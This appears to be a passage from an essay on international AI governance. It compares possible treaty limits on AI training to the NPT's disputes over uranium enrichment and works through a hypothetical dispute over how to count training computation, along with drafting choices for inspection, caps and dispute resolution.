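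Even then, the words "equal rights" would not settle whether the ban was acceptable. A ban that applied to every country, including the United States and China, would treat them all equally. A rule that let existing laboratories keep their most advanced systems but stopped newcomers from building similar ones would be much harder to reconcile with China's 2023 text.

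## Would an AI red line meet the same dispute, and how could it be drafted?

A red line that limits how large a model anyone may train would probably lead to a dispute like the one over enrichment, while one that bans a use of AI probably would not. No government has signed an AI treaty that limits training, so these are inferences from the nuclear record and depend on how well the comparison holds.

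### What each kind of red line resembles

NPT members argue about enrichment and not about bombs, because enrichment also has civilian uses. AI red lines divide in a similar way.

| AI red line | Nearest nuclear rule | Likely argument about a right |
|---|---|---|
| No use of AI to make biological weapons | The NPT's ban on nuclear weapons | Little, because civilian work continues |
| No superintelligence, whatever its purpose | The NPT's ban on all nuclear explosive devices | Whether a particular system is one |
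| No training above a set amount of computation | A ban on enrichment, which the NPT lacks | Large, because the ban stops civilian work |
| No training above that amount without inspection | Enrichment under safeguards | What inspectors may see, and whether they may refuse |

A country that promised not to use AI for biological weapons would give up nothing that its civilian companies want. But a cap on training would stop a company from building a large model to design medicines, and its government could object much as Iran does to limits on its centrifuges.

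A ban on superintelligence is closer to the NPT's treatment of peaceful nuclear explosives, which the treaty forbids despite their civilian purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this approach. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, so a government could not defend such a system by pointing to its medical uses. But nobody could safely test whether a system met that definition. The draft would therefore also restrict steps that lead towards superintelligence, such as training with more than 10^24 computing operations, and those steps have civilian uses, as enrichment does.

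In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) prefer limits on behaviour because they expect limits on the technology itself to fail. They cite the agreement that bars American and Russian warships from manoeuvring dangerously near each other but does not limit the ships themselves, and the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Within a few years, American officials accused China of breaking that pledge, and outsiders had little means of checking. Governments can agree on limits on AI use more easily than limits on training, but training is easier to inspect because large runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of power.

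### Where the comparison breaks down

Many researchers think comparing AI to nuclear technology is misleading. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use the comparison and found that they often discuss its limits. She argues that it can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Five differences affect whether governments would argue about a right to develop AI.

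**AI has no agreed forbidden object.** Everyone has known since 1945 what a nuclear weapon is. Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use, while an AI model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They are right about AI, but they make the nuclear line sound sharper than it is. They treat enrichment to bomb grade as military, yet the same centrifuges make reactor fuel, and Iran claims civilian and naval uses for highly enriched uranium. An AI red line would face the same problem as limits on enrichment, and it would also lack a clearly defined end product like the bomb.

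AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that every government would have a reason to go slightly past any AI red line, because AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. Nuclear weapons are different because a country either has one or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world. The article allows that superintelligence might be an exception, if it gave whoever built it a lasting lead.

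**Software is easy to copy.** When Iran sent enriched uranium to Russia in 2015, inspectors could weigh it. A government that handed over a model could not prove it had kept no copy. AI Frontiers also argues that AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, but this difference is smaller than it seems. Many countries have uranium ore, and suppliers withheld centrifuges, whose designs A. Q. Khan copied. Similarly, few companies can make advanced chips, and smugglers still get some through. But Khan's customers needed years to turn designs into working plants, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can run it immediately on suitable chips.

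Klyman and Piliero report that private companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. A government accused of breaching an AI red line might therefore not know what a company on its territory had done. It might also defend the company for commercial reasons and claim to be defending its national right.

A fixed limit on training computation would weaken over time, whereas uranium enriched to 90% is as useful for a bomb now as it was in 1970. The computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold each year, by an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10^22 operations to match a model that takes 10^24 today. Their draft would allow anyone to use up to 10^22 without approval, and 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025,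 can do that much in a week. Because more efficient training would weaken the cap, the draft also restricts research into it. Those restrictions would affect many more people than the cap and could cause a dispute of their own.

**The leading states would have to restrain themselves.** The NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Jiang (2026) writes in *What is nuclear order?* that China stayed outside the treaty throughout the Cold War because it saw the NPT as a tool of American and Soviet dominance. A cap on AI training would bind the United States and China too, which would weaken the charge of discrimination.

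A freeze on AI would not remove the charge, because American and Chinese companies would keep the powerful models they had already built. According to Hatz, a study by Boudreaux and colleagues concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. A freeze could look similar to every country that is behind in AI. It would also be harder to negotiate than the NPT, whose two main drafters did not have to give up anything they already had.

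Together, the differences make a dispute over rights at least as likely for AI as for uranium enrichment, and they leave less time to settle it. The only difference that clearly helps is that the leading states would be under the same cap.

### A hypothetical training run

Suppose that governments had agreed on a treaty with these two articles. Both are invented, as are the countries and figures that follow.

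- **Article 1:** No party shall train, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to train, an AI system with more than 10^25 computing operations without international inspection.
- **Article 2:** Nothing in this treaty shall affect the right of all parties to develop AI for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity with Article 1.

A laboratory in Country A wants a model that can design antidotes to nerve agents. Hospitals want the antidotes, and the army pays for part of the work. The laboratory starts with a model that a foreign company released before the treaty. It uses this model to write millions of solved chemistry problems, then trains the model further on them. Inspectors had counted the chips in the laboratory's data centre that spring, but nobody had shown them the code or data for this project.

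Country B learns of the model and accuses Country A of a breach. They disagree first about the arithmetic.

| Stage | Operations | Country A counts | Country B counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training abroad, before the treaty | 8 × 10^24 | 0 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Running the model to write problems | 4 × 10^24 | 0 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Further training on those problems | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
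| **Total** | **1.5 × 10^25** | **3 × 10^24** | **1.5 × 10^25** |

Country A says that it trained a model with less than a third of the permitted amount. It adds that another company did the original training, and that writing chemistry problems is a use of AI. Country B says that the limit in Article 1 applies to the whole system, not just the latest stage of work on it, and that this system took one and a half times that amount. It argues that otherwise a laboratory could build a model of any size by dividing the work into stages that each stay under the limit.

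The words "train an AI system with more than" leave unclear which computation counts towards the threshold, much as the NPT leaves unclear what counts as "manufacture". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that some researchers would count only a model's initial training, while others would add later training and the computation spent running the model.

Three other phrases let the two governments go on disagreeing even if they settle the count:

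| Words | Country A | Country B | Nuclear parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "without international inspection" | Inspectors visited the site | Inspectors must see the code and data before training starts | Ordinary safeguards or the wider additional protocol |
| "peaceful purposes" | Antidotes save lives | The army paid, and the model also understands nerve agents | Reactors for submarines |
| "in conformity with" | This project obeys Article 1 | A government that evades inspection cannot rely on Article 2 | Whether a safeguards breach ends the right to enrich |

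Better drafting could settle some of this. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models, which the laboratory would have exceeded thirtyfold. They would also require it to hand over its code, data and an estimate of total computation before it started training. Their definition of a training run covers any process that adjusts a model's parameters, but it is less clear whether it includes computation used to write the training material.

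"Peaceful" is harder to define. Jonas and Braunstein would not count naval reactor fuel as peaceful, while *Treading Lightly Within the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* concludes that nuclear-powered submarines must count as peaceful under the NPT. Lawyers still disagree about submarines after more than fifty years, so they are unlikely to agree quickly on whether an AI model with many uses is peaceful.

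Article 2 protects a project only if it is "in conformity with Article 1", so it adds almost nothing in law. Country A does not need Article 2 for a project that Article 1 already allows. Article 2 would still matter politically, because Country A could tell its public that a foreign rival was attacking a right written into the treaty. The words "without discrimination" might do more, because Country A would have a reasonable complaint if inspectors had approved a similar project in Country B.

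Country B would also be arguing about a finished model. Uranium enriched to 60% needs more work before it can become a weapon, so governments have some time to negotiate. By the time the two countries agreed on how to count, the laboratory could have copied the model and used it.

### Drafting choices and their costs

Negotiators who foresaw this dispute could reduce it in several ways. Each has been tried in some form in nuclear or chemical agreements. The drawbacks listed for AI are inferences.

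| Choice | Precedent | Cost in an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing about a right | The NPT's silence on enrichment | Each government supplies its own reading |
| Name the restricted activity | The chemical treaty's schedules | Negotiators must agree on a list, which soon becomes outdated |
| Set numerical caps that expire | The 2015 deal with Iran | Governments argue about measurement, and about the principle again when the caps end |
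| Make the right conditional on inspection | The 1995 NPT decision that tied the right to safeguards | Inspectors, or the governments behind them, can withhold the right |
| Share the benefits and keep the technology | Fuel banks, and the NPT's offer of peaceful explosion services | Recipients stay dependent on suppliers |
| Declare that the deal sets no precedent | The 2015 deal with Iran | The clause limits legal arguments but not expectations |
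| Appoint an interpreter | The chemical treaty's annual conference | Powerful states must risk losing or keep a veto |

Even if the first draft of an AI treaty leaves out a rights clause, negotiators may add one. Scher and colleagues' draft has no such clause, only a line in its preamble about preserving access to AI's benefits. Other governments would probably ask for more, and China and the other BRICS governments already claim a right to develop AI. When states negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, they copied the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy into its preamble, as *Accommodating Nutopia* points out, although NPT members had been arguing about those words for decades. Drafting a narrow clause early would be safer than accepting a vague one at the end of negotiations.

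**Naming the activity** worked well for chemicals because the drafters could list substances. Scher and colleagues can name some AI activities with similar precision, such as training that uses more than a set number of operations. Other activities require judgement, such as research on specific applications like medical diagnosis, which they permit if it does not "advance general cognitive capabilities" towards superintelligence. A team that improves a model's reasoning to diagnose rare diseases might be on either side of that line, and a new international office would have to decide.

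Scher and colleagues argue that **numerical caps** prevent disputes over the meaning of words. They cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But in the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, based on uncertain estimates from seismic waves. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure explosions. A cap on computation would likewise need a rule for what counts and a way to check it.

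Expiry dates would also work differently for AI. They helped Iran accept limits in 2015 because the limits would loosen later. A fixed cap on training loosens by itself as methods improve, so governments would have to tighten it to keep its original effect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the cap, using tests of what smaller models can do. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body change the cap immediately in an emergency, with the change lasting 30 days. Under either method, governments would have to join without knowing what the cap would be in five years.

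Their draft has no expiry date. The United States and China would both have to agree to relax the cap, so either could keep it in place indefinitely. Countries that were behind when they joined would have reason to want the restrictions to lapse on a set date unless most members renewed them. But the restrictions might then lapse while the danger remained.

**Inspection** could support either a right or only a permission, depending on who may refuse. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, anyone who wants to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Inspectors from either government can refuse, and the draft does not limit their reasons to a fixed list. A company in Brazil or India would therefore have no right to train such a model, even if it followed every rule. A conditional right would give inspectors a deadline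 and a list of grounds for refusal. That would be fairer to the company, but inspectors could no longer stop a project just because it worried them.

**Sharing benefits** appeals to many authors. Wasil and colleagues point out that the nuclear and chemical agencies both help members with peaceful uses, which gives countries a reason to join. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the NPT as a trade in which states accept limits on dangerous capabilities and get safe access to useful ones. Many NPT members would reject that description because they think the treaty also entitles them to make their own fuel.

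Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, members could normally buy AI chips from each other, but selling chipmaking equipment would need American and Chinese consent. They treat the two differently because chips last only a few years, while a factory would let a country keep making them after it left the treaty. Nuclear suppliers have a similar reason for selling fuel but withholding centrifuges, and countries that import chips would probably complain much as countries that import nuclear fuel do.

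Access to AI might still be a better offer than a fuel bank, because reactor fuel is already for sale, whereas most countries cannot afford to build a leading model. A treaty could promise each member a fixed amount of computing time, which would be harder to evade than the NPT's promise of "the fullest possible exchange". But a provider can cut off access to a model in seconds, while a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel it already has.

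**A no-precedent clause** would help negotiators make an exception for one country without giving every other country the same claim, but people may still treat the exception as a precedent. The 2015 deal contained such a clause, yet Pandey (2026) writes that the deal normalised Iranian enrichment under safeguards. If the United States accepted one uninspected training run in a friendly country, other governments would remember it despite the clause.

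**An interpreter** would do most to resolve a dispute like the one between Countries A and B, but governments would find it the hardest choice to accept. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the IAEA as interpreting the NPT's commitments, but the agency has no authority to decide what Article IV means. The START treaties, which reduced American and Russian nuclear arsenals, gave questions of interpretation to a joint commission in which both countries had to agree. Wasil and colleagues report that this settled disputes under the first treaty. Under the latest treaty, Russia stopped attending the commission in 2021 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. A commission that works by consensus can clear up honest misunderstandings, but it cannot rule against a member without that member's agreement.

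Scher and colleagues would refer disputes to a council whose initial members are the United States and China. An accused government would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, much faster than the chemical treaty requires. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself, while every other country could lose a case without having a vote. A larger panel that decided by majority would be fairer, but neither of the two leading AI powers has shown interest in submitting to one.

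### When governments act before anyone decides

How much an ambiguous word matters depends on what the treaty allows governments to do about a suspected breach. In 1968 William Foster proposed judging a nuclear programme's purpose from the facts. Scher and colleagues would presume the purpose instead. Under their draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to build superintelligence.

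The draft then allows any member with "credible evidence" of such an attempt to take "protective actions". These should be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, and must be necessary and proportionate. They include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The council reviews each action, but a government does not need its approval beforehand. Other members promise not to treat an action as aggression if it meets the conditions.

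If the hypothetical treaty had the same provisions, Country B could bomb the laboratory over a disagreement about whether to count the computation that produced some chemistry problems. Country B's reading of the treaty would be reasonable and might be sincere, but Country A could also reasonably call the attack illegal under the UN Charter. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence, but many lawyers would reject that argument when the threat had not yet appeared.

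They have a serious reason for the presumption, since waiting for proof of intent might be fatal if superintelligence could kill everyone. But this makes precision more important. A treaty that makes crossing a numerical threshold grounds for an attack needs a counting rule that both sides accept in advance, and someone who can apply it within days.

### Should negotiators leave the wording vague?

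The best argument for deliberate ambiguity is that almost every state has joined the NPT. A clause that settled the status of enrichment in 1968 might have kept some governments out. Because the text left the question open, each government could describe it at home as a success. The treaty has lasted more than fifty years, and few of its non-nuclear-weapon members enrich uranium.

Ambiguity also lets governments postpone questions they cannot yet answer. In 1968 few could have known which countries would want centrifuges. Negotiators of an AI treaty would know even less about what models will do in twenty years. A precise rule could ban something harmless or miss the real danger. Governments might then find it easier to adapt a broad phrase than to amend a treaty.

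The NPT's success is weak evidence that vague wording helps a treaty succeed. States also joined because they feared their neighbours' bombs, and most never sought enrichment because fuel was cheap to buy. Neither reason depends on how anyone reads Article IV. A vague AI treaty might not have similar incentives for restraint to support it, since AI is useful to every country and companies keep finding new reasons to build larger models.

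The case against ambiguity starts from what happened after Iran's secret plant at Natanz came to light in 2002. The NPT's vague wording had helped governments sign it, but once a breach was alleged, they had no agreed answer about what Iran was entitled to do. Each side could accuse the other of violating the treaty and quote the same article.

The UN Security Council partly made up for this by ordering Iran to stop enriching, whatever its rights. It could not do the same in a dispute over the largest AI models, because the United States and China are the countries most likely to build them, and each could veto any order against itself. An AI treaty would therefore have to settle more questions in its own text than the NPT did.

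Governments would also have less time to settle a dispute over AI. They have argued over Iranian enrichment for more than two decades, with long pauses for negotiation, but a disputed training run might be over in a few months.

These arguments apply to different parts of a treaty, so negotiators can use both. The 2015 deal with Iran left the right to enrich undefined but specified the number of centrifuges. An AI treaty could likewise refer to a right to peaceful development in words that each government could explain to its own public. It would then define exactly which computation it covers, what inspectors must see before training starts, and whether a disputed training run must stop until the dispute is resolved. Requiring a stop is the rule most worth fighting for, because it would give governments time to argue about the others. It would also be hard to obtain, because a country that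 expected to be ahead would have to let its rivals interrupt its work by making an accusation.
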